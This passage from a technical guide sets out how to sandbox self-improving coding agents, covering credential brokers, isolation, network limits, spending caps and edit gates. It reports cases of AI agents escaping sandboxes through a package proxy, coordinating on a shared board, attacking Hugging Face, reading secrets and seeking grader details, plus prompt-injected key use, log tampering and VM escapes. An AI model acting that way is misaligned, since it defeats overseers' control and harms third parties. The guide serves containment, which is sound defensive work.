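A launcher outside the sandbox registers the run with the broker, specifying the run's identifier, one permitted model, one permitted type of call, a budget and an expiry time. The broker creates a long random string called the run token, which the launcher passes to the sandbox with the broker's address. The model provider does not accept this token. Only the launcher can request tokens. It should request a new one for each cycle, set to last slightly longer than a cycle normally takes, and cancel it when the cycle ends.

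The broker checks that each request from the agent carries a current run token and rejects any request that carries another key. The agent is given no other keys, but an attacker can supply one. wal.sh's *How We Contain Claude*, a personal site's notes on an Anthropic post, describes an incident in which an attacker placed their own API key in a workspace file, and Claude used it to upload files to the attacker's account through Anthropic's API. The network proxy approved the connection because the API was on its list of allowed destinations. Anthropic responded by adding a proxy inside the virtual machine that passes only that machine's own session token. For an agent that edits code, the check belongs outside the virtual machine, where the agent's edits can't remove it.

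Next, the broker builds a fresh request instead of forwarding the agent's. It fills in the provider's address, the type of call and the model's name from its own record, and copies only the prompt and a few harmless settings from the agent's request. Fixing the model protects the experiment as well as the budget, because a version that switched to a stronger model would score higher without having a better scaffold. Fixing the type of call blocks file storage, batch jobs and account management, which many providers offer under the same key. The broker should also remove requests for tools that run on the provider's side, such as web search, since these would give the agent internet access that bypasses the sandbox's network.

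Then it checks the money. Let $B$ be the run's budget, $S$ the amount already spent and $R$ the amount set aside for calls still in progress. If the new call has $n_{\text{in}}$ input tokens (the pieces of text by which providers charge) and may produce at most $n_{\text{max}}$ output tokens, at prices $p_{\text{in}}$ and $p_{\text{out}}$, the broker lets it through only if

$$S + R + p_{\text{in}}\,n_{\text{in}} + p_{\text{out}}\,n_{\text{max}} \le B$$

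At $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, a call with 100,000 input tokens and up to 8,000 output tokens can cost at most $0.42. If the budget is $4 and $3.70 is already spent, the broker refuses the call. The Infinity Machine has a default cap of $4 per run and a slightly looser rule, under which an agent stops at its next call once its spending has reached the limit. This call would then go ahead, and the total could reach $4.12. The difference is trivial for one call, but an agent that learned to make ten such calls at once could bring the total to as much as $7.90 if the broker counted only completed calls.

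If the call passes, the broker attaches the real key and sends the call over an encrypted connection. When the answer returns, the broker replaces the reserved amount with the actual cost, calculated from the provider's usage figures. It never uses the agent's own count, because an edit to the agent could alter that count, as one altered the DGM's log markers. The broker records the request and the answer, but not the key, in a log that the agent cannot write to, and returns only the model's answer to the sandbox.

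A grader that uses a language model as a judge needs its own API token and budget, separate from the agent's. Otherwise, an agent that spends the whole budget also stops its own evaluation, and the team may mistake missing scores for bad ones.

The provider key behind the broker should belong to an account that serves only the experiment and has its own spending limit, which still applies if the broker has a bug. On a shared account, the experiment could use up the company's request allowance and slow down the live product, even without a leaked key or a faulty edit.

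This setup keeps the key from leaking through the sandbox. Anthropic, quoted in Willison (2026), notes that credentials that never enter the sandbox "can't be exfiltrated", whether the cause is a user, the model or an attacker. But the broker does not restrict what the agent writes in its prompts, so anything in the sandbox can reach the model provider. The provider's terms on storing and using prompts must therefore be acceptable for the most sensitive file in the sandbox. The broker also helps only if the sandbox's network rules block the agent from reaching any other address.

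### How credentials get in by accident

An inventory covers only the access a team intends to give, so it would miss a credential like the PocketOS token, which nobody planned to give. According to NIST's post, people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files, text documents and logs, and even an agent with strictly limited permissions may find a forgotten credential and use it to get more access. The common routes to such credentials are well known, and each can be checked for in a few minutes.

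| Route | How a credential gets in | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Environment variables | A program inherits the variables of the shell that started it, often including cloud and model keys | Print every variable from inside the sandbox, including those of its first process, and account for each by name |
| Mounted home directory | A developer shares their home folder with the sandbox for convenience, and with it SSH keys, cloud logins and saved tokens | List all mounts from inside; none should lead to a person's home folder or to a running key agent |
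| Container control socket | The agent receives access to Docker's control socket so that it can start test containers, and can then start one with the host's whole disk attached | Look for the socket among the mounts, then try to list containers from inside; the attempt should fail |
| Cloud instance identity | A cloud machine supplies temporary credentials for its role to any program that asks at a fixed local address | Send a request to 169.254.169.254 from inside; the connection itself should fail |
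| Configuration files | Settings files contain passwords, or a repository's stored address includes a token | Scan everything the sandbox can read, including hidden files and the full Git history |
| Build caches | One build step copies a key into the container image and a later step deletes it, but the earlier layer keeps it | Export the image, scan every layer, and read the build history for keys among the arguments |
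| Old logs in the archive | An earlier version printed its environment, or a failed request complete with its headers | Scan the archive before the first cycle and after every later one |

The launcher should run these checks itself, under the same user account as the agent. An engineer who opens a shell by hand gets a different environment, which may lack credentials that the agent can reach. An "unauthorised" reply from the cloud address is a failed check, because some clouds first require a session token that any program on the machine can request. Running the experiment on a machine with no assigned role is safer still.

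Secret scanners look for strings with the shape of a known key, so they will miss a password such as "autumn-harvest". A short list of permitted environment variables and mounts is more reliable than a search for forbidden ones. In Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, a wrapper script clears cloud, GitHub and model keys from the environment before the agent starts, and a file sandbox stops commands from reading outside the project. According to Magpie's documentation, this does not protect a secret in the project folder itself, because the agent is allowed to read there.

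The control socket needs particular care in self-improvement experiments because graders often start a fresh container for each test, and developers may want the agent to test its own edits in the same way. The launcher should start those containers at the agent's request, with fixed settings, so that the agent doesn't need the socket.

A meta agent reads the logs of earlier versions to decide what to change, so old logs can spread credentials in a way they don't in most other software. A key printed in cycle 3 can end up in the context of many later versions, and one of them may copy it into its code. Deleting the line from the log would leave any copies in place, so the team has to revoke the key with its issuer, which makes every copy useless, before cleaning the archive.

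An agent can damage a home directory even if the directory contains no credentials. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reported an allegation that Claude Code had deleted 48,000 of a developer's files. Whether or not the allegation is true, an agent in a sandbox with write access to a shared folder can delete everything in that folder.

### An inventory for a bug-fixing agent

Suppose a company sells booking software and wants an agent that improves itself using the company's bug reports. The task agent reads a report and the code, then writes a fix. The meta agent rewrites the scaffold between cycles. The company picks 300 closed reports that each have a programmer's fix and tests that confirm it.

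| System | Weakest permission for live use | Substitute | What the experiment loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug tracker | Read 300 closed reports | A scrubbed export, stored as read-only files | Questions to the person who reported the bug |
| Source repository | Read the code as it stood before each fix | A separate copy of the files for each bug, without Git history | Reviewers' comments and merge conflicts |
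| Deployment pipeline | Run the test stage | The same test commands in a local container | Faults that appear only during deployment |
| Live database | Read the table structure and sample rows | A local database with the real structure and synthetic rows | Slow queries and odd records at full size |
| Cloud account | Read and write one storage folder | A local program that imitates the storage service | Real delays and permission errors |
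| Package registry | Download libraries | A local mirror of the versions that the 300 bugs need, with no way to publish | Newer libraries that might help with a fix |
| Email and chat | Send to a test address | A local mail server that stores messages and delivers none | Delivery failures |
| Payments | Create charges in the provider's test mode | A simulated provider that replays recorded responses | Changes that the provider has made since the recording |
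| Customer data | Read the attachments to reports | Scrubbed attachments; an engineer drops those that resist scrubbing | Bugs that depend on the removed details |
| Model API | Call one model within a budget | A broker with run tokens | Other models and the provider's own tools |
| Grader's secrets | None | Programmers' fixes, confirming tests and held-out reports on a separate machine | Detailed feedback on failures |

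The only real credential used during the run is the model key at the broker. Before the run, an engineer uses a few read permissions to make the exports and recordings, but none of those permissions enters the sandbox.

It is easy to include the answer in the repository by mistake, because a normal clone contains the whole history, including the later change in which a programmer fixed the bug. An agent that searches the history will find the fix, and its score would then measure how well it searches. Cutting the history protects both the company and the grader's secrets. The tracker export may contain the same answers, since programmers often paste the fix into a closing comment, so the export has to end before the first reply that discusses a solution.

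Bug reports can also contain credentials and hostile text. Customers paste error logs that contain session tokens, and support staff sometimes paste passwords, so the scrubber has to cover free text and attachments as well as the name field. A report from outside the company can also include instructions aimed at the agent, known as prompt injection. These might lead a version of the agent to search for keys and post them somewhere. In this sandbox, it would find a run token that works only at the broker and expires when the cycle ends.

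Before the first cycle, the team can measure how many bugs it can't reproduce with the substitutes. For each of the 300 bugs, it runs the confirming tests in the sandbox, which should fail on the faulty code and pass with the programmer's fix. Suppose 54 bugs don't behave this way, perhaps because the synthetic rows lack the odd record that caused the crash. The team drops them and holds out 82 of the remaining 246 for testing. If 30 of the 54 dropped bugs concern payments, a high final score will be very weak evidence that the model can fix payment bugs.

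## Isolating code, files, compute and network

The bug-fixing agent now holds only a run token that works at the broker, but it can still run any program it writes. The team has to limit where those programs run, which files they can change, how much computing power and money they can use, and what they can contact. The limit on where programs run comes first, because code that gets onto the host (the machine that runs the sandbox) can usually switch off the other limits.

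### What each kind of sandbox shares with the host

A program makes a system call, which is a request to the operating system's kernel, whenever it opens a file, starts another program or sends data. An ordinary container is a group of programs with its own view of the machine's files, processes and network, but its system calls still go straight to the host's kernel, which every other container on the machine also uses. The kernel accepts several hundred kinds of system call, and a flaw in one of them may let a program escape the container.

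A user-space kernel does much of a kernel's work without a kernel's privileges. The best-known example, Google's open-source gVisor, receives the container's system calls, handles most of them itself, and makes a much smaller set of requests to the host's kernel. An attacker therefore usually needs one flaw in gVisor and another in the host to escape the sandbox. The traditional drawback is compatibility, because gVisor has to imitate Linux closely enough for real software to work. In a demonstration by gVisor (2026), three agents, their language models and the chat server that connected them all ran in gVisor sandboxes. The developers say the set-up has no practical purpose, but it suggests that most software an agent needs now runs in gVisor.

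A virtual machine has its own kernel. The processor keeps the machine's memory separate from the host's, and a program on the host emulates devices such as a disk and a network card. A microVM is a small virtual machine that leaves out nearly every other device. To escape, code that has taken over the virtual machine's kernel must exploit another flaw in the emulated devices, the host's virtualisation code or the processor. Docker, the company best known for ordinary containers, uses microVMs in its own sandboxes for coding agents. That suggests the company did not consider containers sufficient for this job, though this is a vendor's design choice rather than a test result.

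Separate hardware means a physical machine that runs only the experiment. It shares no kernel or memory with anything the company cares about, so the remaining routes out are its network connection and whatever the company uses to administer it. The sandboxes on that machine still need to be isolated from one another.

| Isolation | Shared with the host | What an escape takes | Cost in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
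| Ordinary container | Kernel, processor and memory | A kernel flaw or a careless setting | Low |
| Container with a user-space kernel | Processor, memory, and a small part of the kernel's functions | Usually flaws in both the user-space kernel and the host's | Medium to high |
| Small virtual machine | Processor, memory, and the program that imitates devices | A flaw in that program, the host's virtualisation code or the processor | High |
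| Separate hardware | Network and administration links | A flaw in something the machine can reach | None during the run, but somebody has to buy the machine and reinstall it |

The speed ratings for containers, gVisor and virtual machines come from a table in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent. In the same table, Anthropic rates the isolation of gVisor and virtual machines as excellent if they are set up correctly, and that of containers as dependent on the set-up.

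### Start-up time and speed

Anthropic's ratings use words rather than numbers, but a single measured figure would not be much more useful, because the slowdown depends on what the agent does. gVisor adds work to each system call, so it slows a test suite that opens thousands of small files far more than a program that mostly calculates. A virtual machine runs calculations at close to full speed but has to start a kernel and reserve memory.

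Sandbox start-up time hardly matters in these experiments. The Mendel Gödel Machine's 96-hour run consisted of 224 edits and evaluations, which averaged about 26 minutes each. If a stronger sandbox took ten seconds longer to start each time, it would add 37 minutes to the run, or less than 1%.

Slower commands matter more. Suppose the agent spends a share $f$ of its time running commands in the sandbox and the rest waiting for the model. If a stronger sandbox makes commands take $m$ times as long, the run takes

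$$1 + f(m-1)$$

times as long. With $f=0.3$ and $m=1.5$, a 96-hour run would take about 110 hours. These values are only an illustration. A team can find its own by running the founder on the same twenty tasks in each kind of sandbox and timing the commands separately from the model calls. It should also note any test that passes in a container but fails in gVisor, because the grader would otherwise count an unsupported system call as a bad fix.

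### Matching the sandbox to the model

An ordinary virtual machine may not contain a model that is good at finding security flaws. *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a tester who tested whether GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model for security work, could escape from one. The model escaped often enough for the tester to conclude that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain a modern agent with such skills. The tester blamed the amount of software exposed to the agent, and noted that even a virtual display adds to it. This is one tester's result, and it doesn't include an escape rate for a microVM without a display. Still, running a strong model in a virtual machine is not enough to show that the setup is safe.

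Self-modification makes choosing a sandbox harder, because a model's abilities depend partly on its scaffold. Liu and colleagues raised the score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open model, from 50.8% to 93.2% on 60 Polyglot tasks by evolving only the scaffold. In another test, they gave a scaffold evolved with Qwen on SWE-bench to the larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose score rose from 45% to 75%. These scores measure programming rather than sandbox escape, but the two draw on many of the same skills. A team learns little about later versions by testing whether the first one can escape, so it should choose a sandbox for the most capable version the run might produce.

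For a weak model, an ordinary container is good enough to check that the loop works. For a current frontier model, a microVM with only a disk and a network card is a better default. Either should run on a machine that holds nothing else. On cloud machines that cannot run their own virtual machines, gVisor is the natural substitute for the microVM. If the developer of the model reports that the model can find new flaws in widely used software, the experiment needs separate hardware with no route to the company's internal network. In every case, the team should install security updates on the host before each run, because escaping through a known flaw takes much less skill than finding a new one.

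These rules are worth writing down before a better model arrives. Anthropic reports that it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have rejected outright a year earlier. There may be good reasons to widen access like this, but in an experiment it should happen because someone decided to change the sandbox, not because someone entered a new model name in the broker's settings.

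### A reference configuration

The following settings would suit the bug-fixing agent. The numbers are starting points, and the team should adjust them after watching the founder run.

| Setting | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh environment | A new microVM for every edit and every graded bug, always from the same image | Stray processes, altered files and leftover notes cannot affect the next version |
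| Unprivileged user | An ordinary account that cannot become administrator | Many of the kernel's riskiest functions are available only to administrators |
| Read-only root | The system's programs and libraries, on a disk that the sandbox cannot write to | An edit cannot replace the compiler or the test runner to get a better score |
| One writable workspace | 10 GB for the agent's code and the files of one bug | A runaway program cannot fill the host's disk, and every change is in one place |
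| Memory | 8 GB | One version cannot starve the others or the launcher |
| Processes | 256 | A script that keeps relaunching itself soon stops |
| Processor | Two cores | Tests that depend on timing give steadier results |
| Time | 60 minutes for the whole environment | A stuck version ends without anyone watching |
| Spending | $4, which the broker enforces | One run cannot use up the session's budget |
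| Network | The broker's address only | The inventory contains no other service that the agent needs during a run |
| Grader | Separate sandboxes on another machine | The agent cannot read the answers or change its score |

The launcher has to enforce all of this from outside, and the settings only work if the details are right. For example, a fresh environment needs a unique name. Ganesan once started two Infinity Machine jobs in the same second, and both used the same session directory. He cancelled them and added a random suffix to the names.

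The time limit should apply to the environment, not to a single command. In *Hyperagents*, the shell tool's description included a sensible instruction to run long commands in the background. A background program keeps running after the command that started it ends, but destroying the environment stops it.

The sandboxes' combined memory limits should leave room for the launcher and the operating system. Six sandboxes at 8 GB each take 48 GB, which leaves 16 GB on a 64 GB host. Without such a margin, one experiment can use memory that another needs and cause it to be killed. Ganesan lost an early session this way, when the host ran short of memory and killed it before the agent had saved a promising result. Limits can also be too low. A fixed 2 GB limit on one of his verification sandboxes ended the evaluation of a valid solution. The launcher should therefore record why each environment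 stopped, so that the team can tell a wrong answer from a test that ran out of memory.

When a run ends, the launcher stops the environment and copies out the workspace. It should copy only ordinary files, not links, because a link that is harmless inside the sandbox may point to a private file on the host.

#### Where the grader runs

Grading a new version of the agent means running it, so grading needs two separate sandboxes. The agent first works in a task sandbox that contains a bug report and the faulty code, but no answers. The launcher then destroys the task sandbox and moves the proposed fix to a scoring sandbox, which contains the confirming tests for that bug. The agent is no longer running by then, so it cannot read the tests and adjust its fix.

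The fix still runs beside the tests and could interfere with them, for instance by ending the test program early with a signal that means success. The scorer should require a result for every test by name and treat a missing result as a failure. Only the list of passes and failures leaves the scoring sandbox. The Infinity Machine similarly has the fixed part of the system score each solution in its own sandbox and record tool calls itself, so the score doesn't depend on the agent's report of what it ran.

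### What the published experiments used

The three most relevant self-improvement experiments all relied mainly on containers.

| | Hyperagents | Mendel Gödel Machine | Infinity Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Docker containers | Isolated containers | A fresh Docker container, or a sandbox from the cloud provider Modal, for each run |
| Files | A restricted workspace | Read-only access to the host's files | Read-only root and read-only data |
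| Limits | Time, memory and computing power | A budget of 24 edits and 200 evaluations | About an hour and, by default, $4 per run |
| Network | No general outside access | None | Off, except in two research phases |
| Grading | Grader and task data outside the editable part | No access to private tests or their results | A separate sandbox for scoring |

The configurations are mostly alike. The reference configuration differs from the others mainly in using a microVM, but also in how it handles the host's files. Read-only access, as in the Mendel Gödel Machine, prevents an agent from damaging those files but not from reading them, so its safety depends on which folders the container can access. A container that needs one data folder should have access only to that folder.

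None of the three papers reports an escape, but this is weak evidence that containers suffice. Ganesan saw no attempt to escape or to read hidden data, but says he did not search the logs systematically. The agents also had little reason to try, since everything they needed for their tasks was in the sandbox.

### Spending caps

Ganesan added the $4 cap on each run after one agent worked for 40 minutes, read 2.1 million input tokens and cost $7.15, which pushed a session with a $10 budget to $13.88. The session budget only kept new agents from starting, so it did not stop one that was already running.

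The rest of that session cost $6.73, so with the cap the total would have been about $10.73. This is much better, but it still exceeds the budget. In general, if a session has a budget $B$, starts agents whenever completed spending is below $B$, and runs $P$ of them at once with a cap of $c$ each, it can spend almost $B + Pc$. For two agents at a time, a $10 budget could turn into nearly $18. The launcher can prevent this as the broker does for single calls, by setting money aside before it starts an agent. If finished runs have cost $S$ and $k$ agents are still working, it starts another only if

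$$S + (k+1)c \le B$$

Suppose two finished runs cost $3 each and nothing else is running. A third agent may start, because the $6 already spent plus its $4 cap equals the $10 limit. If the finished runs had cost $3.50 each, the launcher would have to end the session or lower the third agent's cap to $3.

One run ended at $4.15, slightly above the cap, because the Infinity Machine checks only what an agent has already spent. That run still produced one of the project's best results, a shorter way to write a quantum state, which would have been lost if the agents had not been instructed to keep their current solution saved at all times. Only five of the 104 recorded runs reached the cap, though the earliest runs had no cap.

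A cloud account's overall spending limit is useful as a last resort, but caps on runs and sessions should take effect first. Modal's limit ended four of Ganesan's language-model runs before they had produced a valid solution. Fixing the number of cycles doesn't limit the bill. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang and colleagues note that an evolved agent could make more or fewer model calls within a cycle, and only a time limit capped them.

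### Network access

A new sandbox should start with no network connections. The team then adds one for each service the inventory lists as necessary during a run. The bug-fixing agent needs a connection only to the broker, because the bug reports, code, libraries and simulated services are already inside the sandbox.

The firewall should run on the host or a separate machine, where changes to the agent can't affect it. It should let the sandbox connect to the broker's IP address on one port and block everything else, including the host, other sandboxes, the company's internal network and the address where cloud machines get credentials. It should also block DNS lookups, which translate domain names into IP addresses, because an agent that already has the broker's IP address doesn't need them. Many networks run both IPv4 and IPv6, so the rules must cover both.

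Some experiments need the internet, but splitting the run into phases keeps most of it offline. The Infinity Machine has a mode in which agents choose their own research problem. Two agents have network access: one searches the literature and writes the task, and the other checks that the problem is still open. The search for a solution and the independent check of the result then run offline. In the first of three trials, the second agent found that others had already beaten the record the search was supposed to break. Text from the internet still enters the offline phases as part of the task, so the launcher should treat it as untrusted.

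Each permitted service becomes part of the sandbox's boundary, because it acts on whatever the agent sends it, often with more access than the agent has. If a permitted package server can reach the internet, a flaw in that server can connect the sandbox to the internet. The team therefore has to check what each service can reach and whether it stores data, because one sandbox may be able to leave text there for another to read.

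### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents from OpenAI's training and evaluation systems broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to be in isolated sandboxes. *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026), by a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, gives a timeline based largely on OpenAI's disclosures.

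The agents' only permitted route out of their sandboxes was a proxy for downloading software packages. Around April, they began looking for a way onto the open internet, and by late May they had found one through flaws in the proxy. They also used the proxy as a shared message board to divide up work. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent posting there but did nothing. On 4 and 5 July, after the agents' traffic had crashed the proxy, OpenAI rebuilt the machine but left a known kernel flaw unpatched.

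According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack on Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July. Green adds that the agents obtained credentials for the company's internal systems and searched staff messages for information about their own evaluation and its grader. By 19 July, they also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters and were reading cloud secrets.

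METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and about 700 that had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, 2026). One shared service lets any two of 1,200 agents exchange messages, which makes 719,400 possible connections between sandboxes that were supposed to have none.

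Green writes that the agents were looking for the benchmark's answers, while METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked. Either way, moving the grader to another machine would not have removed the incentive to look for it. Information about a grader may also be in places that nobody thinks of as part of the experiment, such as staff chat.

These agents were not rewriting their own scaffolds, and they worked on security tasks, which probably made an attack more likely than in a bug-fixing experiment. One incident also doesn't show how often such attacks happen. It is still strong evidence about boundaries, because the proxy was ordinary infrastructure with a legitimate purpose. Even name lookups can be a route out, as OpenAI found in September when an agent in a training run used them to reach an outside chatbot.

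The delay was as damaging as the flaw, with more than a month passing between the first sighting of the message board and OpenAI's first response. When an experiment has only one permitted connection, any attempt to contact something else is unusual enough to alert a person the same day. If traffic to a permitted service has a normal pattern, a sudden rise also deserves an alert. Docker's *17,600 Actions* warns that thousands of individually plausible actions can hide behaviour that has departed from the task, and advises monitoring sequences and bursts as well as single actions.

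### Live package mirrors and frozen package sets

Self-improving coding agents often need new software libraries, so a team will be most tempted to allow access to the package server. According to the agent's shell tool description in *Hyperagents*, the agent had no internet access but could install common Linux and Python packages from a mirror, a local copy of a public package collection. Zhang and colleagues describe the containers as having no general external network access, which is compatible with such a mirror, and they report no misuse of it. But the arrangement resembles OpenAI's, in which a package proxy was the only route to the outside network.

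A live mirror fetches packages from the internet on request, so an agent can try any library without waiting for a person. But the mirror has to accept requests from the sandbox and make requests to the outside world, which connects the two. Even a correctly working mirror may let information out, because a package request contains text that the agent chose. If all sandboxes share the mirror's storage, agents can also use it to pass messages between them.

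Live mirrors can also confound experiments. Suppose version 10 of the agent installs a testing library, and version 40 later installs a newer release of it. If version 40 scores higher, the team cannot tell whether the agent or the library caused the improvement.

A frozen package set avoids these problems. Before the experiment, an engineer downloads exact versions of the packages, records a checksum for each file, and puts them on the sandbox's read-only disk. The agent installs from that disk during the run, so it has no server to attack or leave messages on. The *Hyperagents* code already works partly like this. According to instructions on Mintlify, a site that hosts software manuals, building the *Hyperagents* container image includes downloading the Python packages. The build command uses the host's own network connection, and packages can run code while they install, so the build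 should take place on a machine that holds no credentials and runs no other services.

The frozen set limits which libraries a version can use. If version 12 needs a library that isn't in the set, the installation fails and the version may score badly for that reason alone. The launcher should log each missing package, and a person can add the useful ones between runs. The team then has to grade the incumbent again with the larger set to keep the comparison fair. Freezing also doesn't make a package trustworthy. A malicious library in the set will run in every sandbox, although it can't do much outside without a network connection.

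The frozen set is better for the bug-fixing agent because the team already knows which libraries the 300 bugs need. A live mirror makes sense only if the experiment is about how agents choose new software. Then each sandbox should have its own copy of the mirror, with no shared storage and no way to upload. This follows Docker's advice to separate read and write authority, since an agent that installs packages doesn't need to publish them.

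### Are separate sandboxes enough?

Green's argument extends beyond the flaws in one proxy. In a passage reprinted by Willison (2026), he describes agents in separate sandboxes that left instructions for each other in a shared package cache, which changed what the recipients did. Green says this supplies "the two halves of a worm", a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. One half is a text that takes control of an agent, and the other is an agent that will pass the text on. He then imagines email, chat and shared documents in place of the package cache, and personal assistants belonging to different people in place of the sandboxed agents. The text can still spread even if each assistant is perfectly isolated from the others' computers, because the assistants' job is to read and write messages.

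His evidence for the separate parts is good. In the incident, agents passed on instructions and acted on them, and he cites work by OpenAI's alignment researchers in which models spread self-copying instructions. He also says nobody has yet seen such a worm outside a test. The prediction about personal assistants is therefore a reasonable extrapolation.

A defender of sandboxing can reply that the OpenAI sandboxes were never separate, because they shared a service that stored text. Even strong kernel isolation does not close such a connection. gVisor's demonstration has one by design, since its three agents run in separate sandboxes but share a chat server. On this view, the incident is an argument for stricter sandboxes. Personal assistants need email, but an experiment can run without a shared cache, and the frozen package set removes it with few drawbacks.

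Besides package caches, a self-improvement loop has another shared store, the archive, which it needs to pass code, logs and notes from one version to the next. A version that writes "always skip the slow tests" in its memory file may influence every descendant that reads the file, even if each runs in a fresh microVM with no network. In the Mendel Gödel Machine, such text can also spread outside a version's own descendants, because one method shows an agent the log of an unrelated agent that tried the same task.

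Closing this channel would probably reduce performance. When Liu and colleagues removed the exchange between family lines, the final score on 60 Polyglot tasks fell from 93.2% to 74.6%. They ran few independent repetitions, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

The team can instead limit what passes from one agent to the next. Each new agent in the Infinity Machine receives its parent's solution and a summary of public scores, which leaves less room for stray instructions than complete logs would, although a comment in the code can still contain any text. The launcher, not the agent, should copy material into the archive and record which version wrote each file and which versions later read it. A team can also run two archives that never exchange anything. If a harmful instruction spreads through one, the team can compare it with the unaffected archive and continue from that one. Even if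 an instruction reaches every version in an archive, the sandbox gives it no route to the company's chat, code repository or package server.

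## What the agent may edit and how each edit is tested

A closed sandbox limits the damage from a bad edit, but the team still has to decide which files the agent may change and which changes to keep. The agent may edit any file it needs in order to improve, except those that would let it change its own grade, budget or limits.

Ganesan built the Infinity Machine around nearly the same rule, which he takes from engineers who build agent harnesses. He calls the fixed part the kernel and the editable part the genome. The genome contains the prompts for the task agent and the meta agent, the meta agent's working procedure, the tools with their tests, and a playbook of advice in which every entry cites the runs that support it. The kernel contains the scorers, the gate, the archive and the spending controls.

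*Hyperagents*, by Zhang and colleagues, reports a similar division. Its agents can change prompts, tools, memory, logging, error handling, and the number and order of model calls. They cannot change the grader, the task data, the language model, the number of cycles, or, in the main experiments, the rule for choosing parents.

The rule is easy to apply to the grader but harder to apply to the files the grader uses, such as the logs in the case of the DGM's version 114. The team should therefore check, for every editable file, whether any score, cost figure or limit depends on what the file contains or writes. If one does, a program in the fixed part has to collect that information separately. Agents in *Hyperagents* may rewrite their own logging, which is safe only if the grader doesn't use those logs.

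For the bug-fixing agent, the division could look like this.

| Part of the system | Who may change it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts, tools, memory file, order of model calls | Agent | Most improvements come from here |
| The meta agent's instructions and code | Agent | Without this, there are no meta-edits to study |
| Tests the agent writes for its own tools | Agent | They help it find mistakes, but the grader ignores them |
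| Record of commands and model calls | Team | The grader uses it as evidence |
| Bug reports, confirming tests and grader | Team | Changing any of them changes the score |
| Budget, time limits and network rules | Team | They limit the damage from a bad edit |
| The gate's thresholds and tasks | Team | An agent that could raise a threshold could pass any edit |
| Archive of versions and scores | Launcher; the agent can read it | An agent could otherwise rewrite its ancestors' scores |
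| Rule for choosing parents | Team, unless the experiment is about this rule | It determines which versions have descendants |

### The case for a larger editable part

Everything in the fixed part reflects somebody's guess about what works, and the agent cannot correct a bad guess. In the Infinity Machine, for example, an agent starting on a research problem receives a named strategy, such as "conservative" or "data structure", from a list in the kernel. In the first 16 runs, "data structure" earned an average reward of 0.4 over five attempts, and the other strategies earned nothing over eleven. Agents with the "conservative" strategy often submitted the starting solution unchanged when it was already a record.

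Ganesan replaced the list by hand for mathematics and machine learning. In the next mathematics session, the agents found a way to write a quantum state with ten terms instead of twelve, after finding nothing in the session before. His notes had also pointed them towards the method that worked, so the new strategies may not fully explain the result. The agent could not have made this change itself, even though a list of strategies does not affect how the scorer grades a solution. By Ganesan's rule, the list belonged in the genome, and he plans to let the meta agent propose strategies through the gate.

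Zhang and colleagues went further and let agents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which started as random choice. They ran this version five times and compared it with two fixed rules, random choice and a rule they wrote by hand. The scores below are averages over the held-out tests for paper review and robot rewards, on which the initial agent scored 0.030.

| Rule for choosing parents | Score | 95% interval |
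|---|---|---|
| Random throughout | 0.428 | 0.407–0.432 |
| Random at first, then editable | 0.491 | 0.387–0.512 |
| Hand-written and fixed | 0.532 | 0.384–0.586 |

In every run, the agents soon replaced random choice with a variant of a textbook method, which adds a bonus to the score of any version that has had few children. Later rules also rewarded diversity or increased exploration when progress stalled. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant. The trial shows that agents can write a sensible selection rule, but it gives no reason to expect better results from letting them do so.

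In the trial, the newest version in the archive chose the next parents for the whole search, so one faulty version could misdirect every line of descent until another replaced it. For instance, a rule that always picked the newest version would reduce the archive to a single line. When Zhang and colleagues removed the archive in a separate test, the median fell from 0.710 to 0.0 on paper review and from 0.372 to 0.116 on robot rewards.

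An agent that controls parent selection could also keep its own descendants in the search whatever they scored, without changing the grader. A team that wants to study editable selection can limit this risk by having the launcher draw half of the parents with a fixed rule, so that no version can exclude the others.

### The Infinity Machine's gate

Even when the agent cannot reach the grader, the team still needs a way to decide which edits to accept. In the Infinity Machine, the meta agent reads the records of recent runs, looks for a weakness and proposes one limited edit. It also states the evidence, the suspected cause and the tasks that should improve. The gate then applies four checks.

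1. It compares files. The edit may change only files in the genome, and at most 12 of them. Every file in the kernel must be identical to the original, byte for byte.
2. It runs the edited version on seen tasks and on held-out tasks. On neither group may the score fall more than 0.03 below the incumbent's, on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. It compares costs. The edited version may cost at most 1.5 times as much to run as the incumbent.
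4. It looks for suspiciously large gains. If the score rises by more than 0.3, the edit waits for a person to review it.

The file check uses almost no resources and stops an obviously improper edit before any of its code runs. A read-only disk is still needed because the check examines only the submitted edit, not what the new code does later. The limit of 12 files makes an edit easier to review, but a single changed line can still do harm.

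Allowing a loss of 0.03 prevents the gate from rejecting a good edit because of chance variation. But the gate compares each edit with the current incumbent, so small losses can add up. After ten accepted edits that each lose 0.02 on the held-out tasks, the agent would be 0.20 worse than the founder. Cost can grow in the same way. Five edits that each raise it by the permitted factor of 1.5 would make the agent 7.6 times as expensive. Also comparing each edit with the founder, under separate limits, would catch both problems.

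Holding back edits that produce large gains is a sensible defence against gaming, but it would also delay some legitimate edits. Fixing an unreadable answer format, which the paper-review agent in *Hyperagents* needed, could easily raise the score by more than 0.3. A reviewer could approve such an edit in minutes. Small false gains are the greater problem because this check does not catch them.

The Infinity Machine compares each meta agent's predictions with the result on each task and gives fewer turns to meta agents whose predictions are repeatedly wrong. If a meta agent predicted that an edit would improve one task, but only an unrelated task improved, the gain was probably luck.

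If the search keeps an archive, the score and cost limits should decide only whether an edit replaces the incumbent, so that weaker versions can still be used as parents. The file check should apply to every version, including those that only enter the archive.

### The gate's only decision

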